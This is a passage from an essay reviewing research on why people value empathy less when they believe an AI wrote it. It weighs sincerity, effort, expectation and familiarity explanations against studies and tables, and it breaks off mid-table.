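Findings from average adults may also not apply to isolated people. University students have classmates nearby and most French adults have somebody to eat dinner with, while a housebound widower has little company for a chatbot to displace. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the study with Sam, told UBC News that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults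 who talked to a chatbot. But in the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also declined among people who only answered questions about it, so a decline alone can't show that the chatbot helped. Testing this would take a randomised trial of isolated people, preferably one in which some of them get a daily text from a person.

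## Sincerity and effort as explanations

People who would wait for a stranger to read about their bad week, even without a reply, must want something besides good wording. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the label studies with Rubin, suggested two possibilities in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She argued that people can't sense that anyone shares their pain or joy once they know a machine wrote the words. She also argued that a machine's empathy takes no effort, so it doesn't show people that they matter.

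The sincerity and effort accounts give different causal explanations, though people often conflate them. In both, the job-seeker learns that a chatbot wrote "of course it hurts". On the sincerity account, she believes that chatbots feel nothing, so the words seem insincere and comfort her less. On the effort account, she concludes that nobody gave up time or attention for her. She therefore can't tell from the message who is close to her or who would help her next time, so it comforts her less.

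Sincerity and effort can occur separately. A friend who is heartbroken for someone but types "ugh, sorry" between meetings is sincere and makes almost no effort. A copywriter who spends an afternoon on a condolence letter for a client works hard and may feel nothing. A chatbot lacks both feeling and effort, so ordinary comparisons between chatbots and people can't show whether recipients miss the feeling or the effort.

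### What people think a machine can feel

The sincerity account depends on what people believe about a machine's mind. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions, *experience* and *agency*. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and joy. Agency is the capacity to think and act, including recognising other people's emotions. People gave the robot some agency but hardly any experience.

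If people see chatbots the same way, an AI label should slightly lower ratings of understanding, which needs only agency, and have a larger effect on ratings of shared feeling, which needs experience. Ratings of the separate components roughly follow this pattern.

A machine that does seem to feel can instead unnerve people. In a 2012 study by Kurt Gray and Wegner, people found a supercomputer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan. This resembles the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at machines that seem almost human. *Psychology of robots and AI*, a chapter from Gray's laboratory, reviews the uncanny valley alongside distrust of algorithms.

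People may dislike a chatbot that claims its heart sank because it seems insincere or because it makes them uneasy, and the two reactions are easy to confuse. Readers who are sure the chatbot feels nothing will think the claim is fake, while those who half believe it may find it creepy. The sincerity account explains only the first reaction.

Comments from users mostly fit the first kind. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), people tried a chatbot designed to help them think differently about stress. One said they didn't trust software that can't feel emotions, and another said, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying." But a third found a message kind despite knowing it was automated, and a fourth could tell it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding". The researchers hadn't asked about attitudes to AI, so the comments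 came from people who felt strongly enough to raise the subject. They show that some people's reasoning fits the sincerity account, while others with the same belief about the machine don't mind.

People may also come to see machines as more empathic without deciding that the machines have feelings. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), participants who had friendly chats with an AI for about five minutes a day came to see AI as more empathic and more alive. The researchers suggest that participants may have credited the chatbot with agency but not necessarily with experience. If they are right, people who believe that a machine feels nothing don't always find its words empty.

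Researchers have to change what people believe about the machine to test the sincerity account properly. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues led participants to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no particular motive. Participants who believed it had a caring motive found it more empathetic than the other two groups did, and the effect was larger with a more sophisticated AI.

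This is good evidence that beliefs about what lies behind an AI's replies affect how empathic the replies seem, but it is less clear how. Participants also behaved differently towards the AI, so those who expected it to care may have been friendlier and received friendlier replies. A motive also isn't quite the same as a feeling, since someone could believe that a company built a chatbot to look after its users without believing that the chatbot minds what happens to them.

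### What effort tells the recipient

Perry's other explanation treats empathy as a costly signal, which people believe because it takes time, effort or sacrifice to give. She pointed out in 2023 that AI empathy "entails no emotional or time cost". She developed the idea in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), where she argues that receiving genuine human empathy leads people to expect more closeness and commitment from the relationship in future. On this view, empathy loses some of its value when it takes little effort or is automated or outsourced, because it then predicts little about how the relationship will develop.

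Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that people who show each other empathy build a bond they can rely on when they need help later. According to the same article, the psychologist Molly Crockett separates "thin" from "thick" empathy partly because a chatbot gives up nothing by showing concern.

An invented example shows how cost makes a signal informative. Suppose the job-seeker thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague would help her in a real crisis. The colleague then spends an evening on the phone with her. She thinks 60% of people who would help in a crisis would do that, and only 10% of those who wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is someone who would help is now:

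0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

(The 50% starting point appears on both sides and cancels out.) Suppose instead that he sends a kind message that she knows a chatbot wrote for him in ten seconds. Nearly anyone might do that, so she puts the figures at 90% and 70%:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 56%

The message may be better worded than anything he said on the phone, but it has barely changed what she expects of him. It is still slightly good news. The effort account requires only that a low-effort message be uninformative, not that it be insulting.

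Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. If people simply dislike AI, a note saying that AI helped with a message should make the sender look worse whatever the message says. If AI help makes a message weaker evidence about the sender, the note should make a kind message look less kind and an unkind one less unkind.

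In their first study, 119 participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event that the community then criticised. They read a message from a friend, John, who either took the blame or put it on them. Some versions carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two answers with a formula much like the one above:

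score = warm / (warm + cold)

Answers of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one would give the message a score of 0.80. A score of 0.50 would mean that the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. The AI label made the apology weaker evidence that he is warm and the blame weaker evidence that he is cold.

The second study added thanks and bragging, and asked directly how warm the sender was. The label made people who thanked or apologised seem less warm, but not those who bragged or blamed. This fits the idea that the label makes messages less informative, but it doesn't rule out a general dislike of AI. That dislike could have made people who bragged seem colder while the less informative message made them seem warmer, so that the two effects cancelled out.

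Perry's account explains responses to strangers less well. In the label studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants thought the human reply came from another participant, whom they had no reason to expect to meet again. An anonymous stranger's kindness is very weak evidence of future closeness or help, yet the human label raised ratings. Perry could answer that people learn to value effort among friends and family and then value it in strangers too, much as people enjoy sweet food when they don't need the calories. That's plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because people could then respond to signs of effort even when those signs don't predict closeness or help.

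### The florist's note

Having a human do the same job can show whether people object to machines in particular. Dorigoni and Giardino did this in *The illusion of empathy: evaluating AI-generated outputs in moments that matter* (2025). They told 120 participants about Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just given birth or because she was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers with a short printed note that ended "I'm with you with all my heart. With love, Roberta."

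Participants rated the note from 1 to 5 for authenticity, respect and creativity. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, had used ChatGPT, or had asked the florist, a stranger, to write it, and they rated it again. There were 40 people in each group. Their average ratings for authenticity were:

| Who had written the note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | +0.52 |
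| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | −1.70 |
| The florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | −1.65 |

This is a problem for any explanation that relies on ChatGPT being a machine. A florist can feel sorry for a dying woman and has to spend time thinking of what to say, yet people marked down the florist's note almost as much as ChatGPT's. Ratings for respect also fell for both, by 1.02 points for ChatGPT and 0.75 for the florist, while learning that either had written the note didn't reliably change how creative it seemed. People objected to the note because it wasn't really from Roberta, not because they thought it was badly written.

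The sincerity account is consistent with this result if it concerns the sender's feelings rather than the writer's. "I'm with you with all my heart" is sincere only if Roberta feels it, and neither a florist nor ChatGPT can feel it for her. The effort account also fits, since Roberta avoided the work of writing the message in both cases. The experiment therefore counts against the narrow claim that people object because machines can't feel, but it doesn't show whether they thought Roberta's message lacked sincerity or effort.

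Participants may also have felt that Roberta had been dishonest. She signed a note she hadn't written, and they found out. Evidence from senders makes this plausible. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* reports that having a friend secretly write a message caused as much guilt as having AI write it. Printed greeting cards didn't cause this guilt, because everyone knows that the sender only chose the card. A card takes little effort and contains someone else's words, so neither seems to be enough to make senders feel guilty. However, recipients may not mind the same things that senders feel guilty about.

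The similarity between the florist and ChatGPT is also uncertain, because with 40 people in each group, the florist's true drop could be about 0.6 points smaller or larger than ChatGPT's. Asking people to rate the same note twice also suggests to them that their rating should change. In Dorigoni and Giardino's second study, participants found the florist's note more authentic than ChatGPT's when Anna was dying, but this result is hard to rely on. The paper describes the study in one place as 40 people ranking four sources and in another as a comparison of four separate groups. Its averages for the friend and for AI are also identical to the before and after averages in the ChatGPT row above.

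Better support comes from an earlier experiment by Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei with 208 adults, described in ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*. Participants wrote to an imagined old friend, Taylor, about burnout, a conflict at work or an approaching birthday. They learned that Taylor had drafted a "thoughtful" reply and then revised it alone, with AI, or with help from a member of an online writing community. Those who heard that AI had helped were less satisfied with the friendship and less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend. Help from the human had much the same effect, with no significant difference from AI help on any of the main measures, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023).

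An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) calls this "emotional outsourcing". Its examples include a university that pays a freelancer to express sympathy to students and a man who hires Will Smith to tell him what to say to a woman he likes. The essay argues that the trouble with AI here is that the author is "not bound up in the relationship", rather than that the author isn't human. This explains the florist and the writing community well.

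This explanation fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot that replies in its own name isn't standing in for anyone. Being an outsider also can't explain why people prefer a reply they think a stranger wrote, since the stranger is an outsider too. But unlike the florist, the stranger read about the person's experience and answered it directly. The stranger therefore spent a few minutes on the reply and might have felt something, so either effort or sincerity could still explain the preference.

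### When people judge the effort for themselves

The effort account assumes that people see more effort in a human's reply than in a machine's. In all four of the card-deck studies, Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort the responder had put in, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Participants knew which replies came from AI, and they still thought the AI had put in more. The other two columns show how much higher a reply scored for empathy, on a seven-point scale, with each extra point of effort that a participant saw in it:

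| | AI's lead in effort | Human replies: empathy per point of effort | AI replies: empathy per point of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Study 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Study 3 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Study 4 (own experiences) | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Replies that seemed to take more effort were rated higher, whether they came from humans or AI, but this link was stronger for human replies. The difference in strength was clear in Studies 2 and 3 but could be due to chance in Study 4 (p = .066), which had far fewer ratings. Perceived effort was related to feeling heard in the same way. In Study 1, people chose the human deck about three percentage points more often for each extra point of effort they saw in the human replies compared with the AI's.

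Taken literally, these results contradict half of Perry's argument. People do seem to care about effort, and more when a human makes it, but they don't see machine empathy as effortless. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may really see effort in the AI's replies without considering that writing them is effortless for an AI. Or asking about an AI's effort may be a "category error" that participants got around by answering as if the AI were a person.

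In the second case, the participants were in effect judging how much work the text would have taken a person. A long reply that picks up every detail would score well, so the AI would come out ahead. That would also explain why effort mattered less for the AI, because a rating of a human's effort also reflects how much the person was willing to do. The effort account would then survive with a small correction, that effort is informative to the recipient only if it demands something of whoever makes it.

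These findings don't show that seeing effort makes people feel cared for. Wenger and colleagues didn't vary effort. They had participants rate both effort and empathy for the same reply, and someone moved by a reply may assume that the writer worked hard on it. The explanation for Taylor's reply has the same problem. Participants who thought Taylor had made less effort were less happy with the friendship, but the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help, not the effort, so participants may have been disappointed with Taylor first and then judged that Taylor had made less effort.

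The words people use don't separate sincerity from effort either. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed AI-generated messages, such as an apology, to over 1,300 Americans, according to a University of Michigan article. When participants knew AI had generated a message, they described the sender as "lazy" and "insincere" and complained of a "lack of effort", but when they thought a person had written it, they called the sender "genuine" and "thoughtful". *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, a summary of the work by Rubin and colleagues from British Friends of the Hebrew University, combines the two explanations by defining perceived authenticity as the belief that someone "genuinely invested time and emotional effort".

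People may have a good reason to mix up sincerity and effort. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,649 British participants, on how people judge someone who hands a task to AI. Participants judged the person more harshly for social tasks, such as writing wedding vows, than for practical ones, such as writing code. The researchers conclude that saving effort on a social task makes the result seem less authentically the person's own and makes the person seem to care less about the task.

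If so, people judge sincerity partly by effort, and the two explanations are connected when the sender is human. A groom who spends three evenings on his vows probably means them. The link may not hold for a machine, because someone who is certain that it has no feelings won't change their mind on learning that it ran for an hour. This would be another explanation for Wenger and colleagues' finding that effort counts for less in an AI's reply.

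### When researchers set the effort

At a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, Perry described experiments that tested the effect of effort by changing how much of it people thought went into a message. According to the summary of her talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, the researchers varied the effort of both the person telling a story and the person responding to it, and found that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

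This is the right kind of experiment, but the summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. If people who learned that the responder had worked hard felt better supported than people who learned the opposite, effort made the difference. If feeling supported was only correlated with how much effort people perceived, the finding has the same weakness as the one from Wenger and colleagues.

A small experiment by Elizabeth Kim (2026), in *Does it matter who wrote it?*, varied effort and authorship at the same time. All 165 participants so far have read the same thank-you note from a coworker. Kim told them that the coworker had written it, that AI had written half of it, or that AI had written all of it, and that it had taken either 20 seconds or 20 minutes. She then asked how appreciated they felt and how their sense of connection had changed:

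| What participants were told | Felt appreciated (0–10) | Change in connection |
|---|---|---|
| Coworker wrote it in 20 minutes | 8.4 | +4.6 |
| AI wrote it in 20 minutes | 5.8 | +2.5 |
| AI wrote it in 20 seconds | 2.4 | −0.8 |

The extra time raised appreciation for the AI's note by 3.4 points. When both notes took 20 minutes, appreciation was another 2.6 points higher for the one with a human author. So effort seems to matter a great deal, but something else matters too. Kim also reports that people felt less appreciated after the AI's 20-minute note than after a note the coworker had written in 20 seconds, which effort alone can't explain.

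These figures are provisional, because Kim is still collecting data and each of the six groups has only about 27 people. The stated times are also hard to believe. Writing the 58-word note in 20 seconds would mean typing about 174 words a minute, which hardly anybody can do. Participants who noticed would have assumed that the coworker took longer, which would have made the quick human note look better than it should. It is just as hard to picture what someone does for 20 minutes while AI writes the note. Some participants may have imagined a coworker patiently trying one version after another, and others may not have believed the stated time.

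The machine's lack of feeling can't explain the remaining 2.6-point gap either, because the sender was always a human coworker. Participants may have thought that a person who needs AI to say thank you isn't very grateful. Testing the sincerity explanation for chatbots themselves would require an experiment in which the chatbot replies in its own name, and one group of participants is led to believe that it has feelings while the other is led to believe that it doesn't.

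It would also help to know which kinds of effort recipients value. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health communities. The tool made replies easier to write, but even participants who found the replies helpful wondered whether the responder had really engaged with the person asking for support. The researchers distinguish this engagement from effort that only gets in the way, such as not knowing how to begin. If a shy man spends an hour on the first sentence of a message to a bereaved colleague, she probably cares more that he thought about her than that he got stuck. She might lose nothing if an AI tool removed only the difficulty of starting, though she couldn't tell from the message that this was all it had removed.

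### A reply to Perry

Tagesson and Stenseke, two philosophers at Lund University, replied in *Frontiers in Psychology* to Perry's 2023 article. They accept that AI may never share anyone's feelings, but they don't think people's attitudes to AI or the shortcomings of current systems rule out artificial empathy being valuable or genuine.

They argue that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy doesn't become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. This is true, but a parent's empathy also leads to meals, protection and patience, which help even a child who never thinks about the motive behind them. A chatbot's message of comfort helps mainly by being read and believed, so it does much less for a reader who doesn't believe it.

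They also argue that attitudes can change, citing the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The experiment supports this, and it counts against Perry's claim that knowing about the AI "demolishes" any sense of shared feeling. But it also supports the sincerity account, because ratings changed when participants' beliefs about the AI's motive changed. It calls into question whether those beliefs are fixed. Whether anyone should encourage people to believe that a chatbot cares depends on whether that belief is true.

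Tagesson and Stenseke's answer to the effort account is weaker. They cite a 2022 study by Hasson and colleagues in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. Tagesson and Stenseke think the people who got those hugs wouldn't have found them less genuine if they had learned what the huggers believed. They may be right, but the study changed the beliefs of people giving empathy, and the disagreement with Perry is about people receiving it. Even someone who believes empathy is unlimited needs time and some nerve to hug a stranger, and can choose not to.

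Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that Perry is judging the wrong kind of machine. Current chatbots respond with empathy to anyone, whereas people save most of theirs for a few. They imagine an algorithm that would treat one person as more important than anyone else and show that person more empathy as the relationship deepened. They expect the user to find its concern genuine, since some people already have strong feelings for their AI companions.

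Such a machine would answer part of Perry's complaint, because its user would get something that nobody else gets. Its empathy would even predict future support, since the machine would reliably be there the next night. But its user would have known that before it responded. In the earlier example, the evening on the phone was informative because the colleague might not have called. If a machine would respond in the same way whatever happened, both percentages in the formula are 100, and the job-seeker's estimate stays at 50%. The machine's empathy would work as a signal in Perry's sense only if the machine could withhold it and the job-seeker believed that it sometimes did.

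## Expectations, attitudes and familiarity as explanations

The job-seeker may have partly formed her opinion of the chatbot's reply before she reads it. She may dislike AI or have a fixed idea of what machines are like, and either could change her rating even if she never considers whether the reply is sincere or how long it took to write. The sincerity and effort accounts, by contrast, both assume that she reads the reply and then draws a conclusion about whatever sent it.

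### How an expectation can change a rating

If people simply dislike AI, an AI label should lower every rating they give, including those unrelated to feelings. The label lowered ratings of quality and trust in the study by Ruben and colleagues, but not ratings of clarity in the study by Reis and colleagues. Rubin and colleagues found that it barely lowered ratings of replies that emphasised understanding.

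A stereotype of machines as competent but cold fits those exceptions better. People who hold it expect a chatbot to understand their situation but not to care about it, so the AI label should lower their ratings of shared feeling and concern but have little effect on their ratings of understanding. The sincerity account predicts the same pattern, but a stereotype could make the words seem colder even to people who never consider whether the chatbot means them.

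A warm reply contradicts the stereotype, and the surprise could push her rating either way. Suppose a reply deserves 5 out of 7 for empathy, and she expects a 3 from a chatbot and a 6 from a person. Her rating might move a quarter of the way towards what she expected, which psychologists call assimilation:

chatbot: 5 + 0.25 × (3 − 5) = 4.5

person: 5 + 0.25 × (6 − 5) = 5.25

Or it might move the same distance away from what she expected, which they call contrast:

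chatbot: 5 − 0.25 × (3 − 5) = 5.5

person: 5 − 0.25 × (6 − 5) = 4.75

Because she expects less of the chatbot, she rates it 0.75 points below the person in the first case and 0.75 points above in the second. Most experiments find lower ratings under the AI label, so if expectations explain this, assimilation must usually be stronger than contrast. In both cases the gap is a quarter of the difference between her two expectations, so it would disappear if she came to expect as much from chatbots as from people.

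### When a chatbot does better than expected

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 199 employed Americans how much capacity for empathy they expected humans and AI systems to have. On average, they rated humans 6.41 out of 7 and AI 2.69.

In a later experiment, 499 people talked with a GPT-4o chatbot about a bad encounter. Half of them believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. Afterwards they rated the support giver's empathy from 0 (less than expected) to 100 (more than expected), with 50 meaning exactly as expected. The chatbot averaged 71.9 when labelled as AI and 65.5 when labelled as human (d = 0.28).

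This doesn't contradict the usual label effect, because the question was about how far a reply was from what was expected. In the assimilation example above, the chatbot's reply exceeds expectations by 1.5 points and the person's falls short by 0.75, but the person's reply still gets the higher rating.

The difference was also oddly small. Before the conversation, the same participants had rated their expectations of AI 3.4 points below their expectations of humans on the seven-point scale. If they had judged the same chatbot against such different standards, the AI label should have had a much bigger advantage. The expectation questions were about capacities such as feeling sorry for someone, which may explain the small difference. A regular ChatGPT user may be certain that it can't feel sorry for her and still expect its messages to sound sympathetic. The low scores for AI may therefore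 reflect the belief behind the sincerity account more than any expectation about what a chatbot will write.

A further experiment with 294 people goes against the usual label effect. They also talked to the same chatbot under one of the two labels, and those who knew it was an AI thought the support was more effective (d = 0.33). Raveendhran and Foulk attribute this to the AI exceeding expectations. But they measured effectiveness by asking whether participants could "really count on this form of support" after negative encounters, and people may count on a chatbot because it is available at any hour. Participants also thought the AI more likely than the hotline worker to help them with other problems in future, a larger difference (d = 0.52).

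Expecting a machine to feel nothing can also help people by making them less afraid of being judged. In another of the experiments, 600 people imagined arriving late for a bookshop job and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same supportive message, attributed to either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5) and felt less anxious (d = 0.57). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, had similar results whether the human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline.

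By contrast, Rubin and colleagues found that people felt better after replies labelled human than after replies labelled AI. Embarrassment may explain the difference, since being told off for lateness gives people a reason to fear what a listener will think. The benefit to mood also seems less certain outside the imagined bookshop scenario. When 448 people described real encounters to either GPT-3.5 or a person, those who talked to the AI again feared judgment less, but the two groups didn't differ in mood, anxiety or stress.

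### Treating computers as people

Older research suggests that people may respond to a machine's kindness without considering their beliefs about machines. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people "mindlessly" applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that the human brain has not evolved quickly enough to treat media differently from real people and places.

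In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then evaluated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer rated it higher (5.6 versus 4.5), much as people give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself. Each group had only about ten students.

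Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no politeness effect, with both groups averaging 5.7. Heyselaar thinks novelty produced the original result, because students in the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing and had never used one that behaved socially. Alternatively, today's participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The failed replication is weak evidence about whether people respond socially to chatbots, because a desktop tutor that calls itself "this computer" is so unlike a chatbot. It does undermine the claim that such responses are automatic and permanent.

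The label effect rules out the strongest version of the theory, because the label on a supportive message would make no difference if people responded only to social cues. A weaker version could still help explain why people rate openly labelled machine replies so highly. Festor and colleagues suggest that readers may rely on mental shortcuts set off by the wording. But one chatbot user interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* described something more deliberate, saying that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, because that makes it more comforting.

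Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, brought together 162 studies that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human in the same role. The machine had to perform as well as the human, so differences should come mainly from what people thought they were dealing with. The researchers could pool results from 146 of the studies. A negative figure means a lower score for the machine:

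| Lower with machines | Hedges' g | No reliable difference | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | Trust, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | Trust, as people report it | −0.11 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | Disclosing personal information | 0.03 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 |
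| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | Performance on the task | 0.01 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | −0.16 |
| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.28 | Adapting to the partner | 0.00 |

People confided in and relied on machines about as much as they did humans, but they were less generous to machines and less troubled by treating them badly.

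People also saw machines as less competent than humans, which fits poorly with the stereotype of machines as competent but cold. The competence gap was larger for physical robots (−0.67) than for virtual agents (−0.23), which are closer to chatbots. None of the pooled studies used generative AI, so they mostly measured opinions of robots and scripted programs. Opinions of a model that can write a good condolence letter may be quite different.

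Only five of the studies measured perceived empathy, and their pooled estimate was −0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.21. That interval is too wide to support or contradict the newer label experiments. When Zhou and colleagues combined empathy with rapport and similar qualities, machines did much worse in interactions that people only imagined (−0.71) but no worse in real-time ones (0.08). Perhaps people rely on stereotypes when they have only a description. However, the two sets of studies also differed in other ways. Participants in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues also read actual replies and still rated them lower under the AI label.

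### Who minds the label

If dislike of AI explains the label effect, people who like AI should show a smaller one. In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI gave higher ratings for quality, understanding, shared feeling and concern. Those more enthusiastic about technology in general also gave higher ratings on all four measures in the first experiment, but only on quality in the second. Participants' age and capacity for empathy made no difference. The main results, including the higher ratings for the machine's advice, held after adjusting for all these factors.

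These data can't show whether dislike of AI causes the label effect. People who liked AI gave higher ratings overall, but many of them thought they were rating a human's advice. They may be generous raters, or they may like how GPT-4 writes, since it wrote half the texts. To test the dislike explanation, researchers would need to check whether the AI label lowers ratings more among people who dislike AI, and adjusting for attitudes doesn't do that. Participants also answered the attitude questions after reading the advice, so some may have come to like AI more because they had just read good advice labelled as AI-written.

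Participants' comments in the 2026 stress-chatbot study *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* suggest that people object to the chatbot for different reasons. One participant disliked "the fact that it was not a real person". Another said it was "trying too hard, like mimicking empathy but not quite getting there". Better writing might satisfy the second participant but probably not the first. A third liked being able to vent "without fear of judgment", which fits Raveendhran and Foulk's findings. All 100 participants worked for a large technology company and 95 had used chatbots for at least six months, so inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the complaints.

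Culture might matter too, though the evidence is indirect. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* (2022), Chinese participants found a service robot warmer and more humanlike than American participants did, but no more competent. If people rate AI lower because they think machines are cold, the label effect should be smaller in China. This is a guess, and it shouldn't be extended to East Asia as a whole. According to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, most earlier studies of Japanese participants found negative attitudes to robots on only part of a standard questionnaire, and on a different part each time.

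*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (2023) found that Eastern users used more emotional language, both positive and negative, than Western users when discussing low moods with a chatbot. This shows a willingness to confide, which may have little to do with how people rate the reply. None of these three studies compared identical supportive messages under human and AI labels. Zhou and colleagues found no robust effect of participants' age, sex or location on responses to machines, but most of their samples were Western.

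There is even less evidence about loneliness. A lonely person might welcome warmth from any source, or be more hurt to find that no one is behind it. Festor and colleagues suspect that people in acute need, such as those in palliative care, may be more reluctant to accept empathy from AI, but they didn't measure how much empathy their participants needed.

### What happens as people get used to machines

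Familiarity could make machine empathy more or less appealing. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but no longer did after three weeks. In others, people found a chatbot less likeable with each conversation. If the same happens with supportive chatbots, their replies will lose some of their appeal whether they are labelled as AI or human. But people may also stop expecting machines to be cold, which would shrink the label effect.

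Festor and colleagues suggest that this second change may already have weakened the label effect in their own study. But expectations were still low when Raveendhran and Foulk asked about them in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Respondents rated AI's capacity for empathy at an average of 2.77 out of 7. The difference in fear of judgment has also been fairly steady. It was 0.34 and 0.44 standard deviations in their two experiments from 2021 and 0.43 in the one from 2023, although the tasks were not the same.

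Regular users may also stop basing their expectations of machines on human relationships. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposal that they gradually develop separate social scripts for machines. Someone with such a script might enjoy a chatbot's sympathy without expecting it to be like a person's. She might rate a message highly when it is labelled as AI-written, but find the same message disappointing from a friend who had AI write it.

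*A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) is the closest look at how responses change with exposure. The researchers showed people puns labelled as coming from an AI or a human and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. The analysis covered 57 people, who found the puns equally funny under both labels, which counts against a general dislike of AI. The result fits the sincerity account, because a pun can be funny whether or not the teller feels anything.

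The brain recordings did differ. Puns attributed to AI produced a smaller N400, a response about 0.4 seconds after a word, which is larger when the word doesn't fit what came before. They also produced a larger late positive potential, a slower response that tends to accompany emotional engagement. Rao and colleagues think participants were surprised that an AI could tell good jokes. Yet the late response to the AI's jokes grew over the session, while the response to the human's shrank. Surprise should fade after dozens of decent puns, so growing enjoyment seems a better explanation for the later part of the session. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because only the AI group spent three minutes chatting with their supposed joke-teller beforehand.

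Very few brain studies vary the stated source, and the two described here don't examine comfort either. *It's all in your head* found that people's brains responded differently to negative words when they expected a human, rather than a computer, to judge their personality. *Neural correlates of evaluative bias against artificial intelligence-labeled versus human-labeled artworks* (2025) found a bias against AI-labelled art in both brain activity and ratings. These results suggest that the label affects more than how people choose to answer a questionnaire. They can't show whether the effect comes from a stereotype or from a belief that machines feel nothing.

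*Minds Versus Codes* (Shitova, 2026) found that people who doubted AI's capacity for emotional authenticity changed their attitudes after seeing advertisements made with AI. But an advertisement can move viewers even if its makers don't care about them, so the finding may not apply to a chatbot that says it is sorry for someone's loss.

### What each explanation predicts

Perry's argument also suggests a relationship account, in which the job-seeker mainly wants comfort from somebody who is, or might become, part of her life. This account overlaps with the other three, but their predictions differ about when the label effect should shrink.

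Replies that offer only understanding are a fairly good test of these explanations. People rate such replies only slightly lower when they are labelled as coming from AI. The effort and relationship accounts have a harder time explaining this small difference, since a person who works out exactly why someone is upset has also given her time and attention.

The relationship account also does not easily explain the label effect that Rubin and colleagues found with strangers, though the effect might be larger with a friend.

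People may respond less well to empathy labelled as AI because they hold a stereotype that machines sound cold, or because they judge the empathy to be insincere. Studying familiarity would be the best way to distinguish these explanations. Years of warm replies should weaken the stereotype, but someone can talk to a chatbot every day and remain sure that it feels nothing. Testing this would require repeating an experiment in which replies are labelled as human or AI, using the same people over months.

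The table gives each account's prediction for the label effect. "Tested" means that an experiment with supportive or appreciative messages bears directly on the prediction:

| | Familiarity grows | The human is a stranger | Effort is visible | The reply offers only understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincerity** | Persists while people think machines feel nothing. *Untested* | Persists, since strangers have feelings. *Tested: it does* | Changes little. *Untested* | Small or absent. *Tested: it is small* |
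| **Effort** | Persists, or grows as people learn how fast AI writes. *Untested* | Persists if the stranger took some trouble. *Tested: it does* | Shrinks. *Tested: it did for a coworker's note, in provisional data* | Persists. *Tested: little of it remains* |
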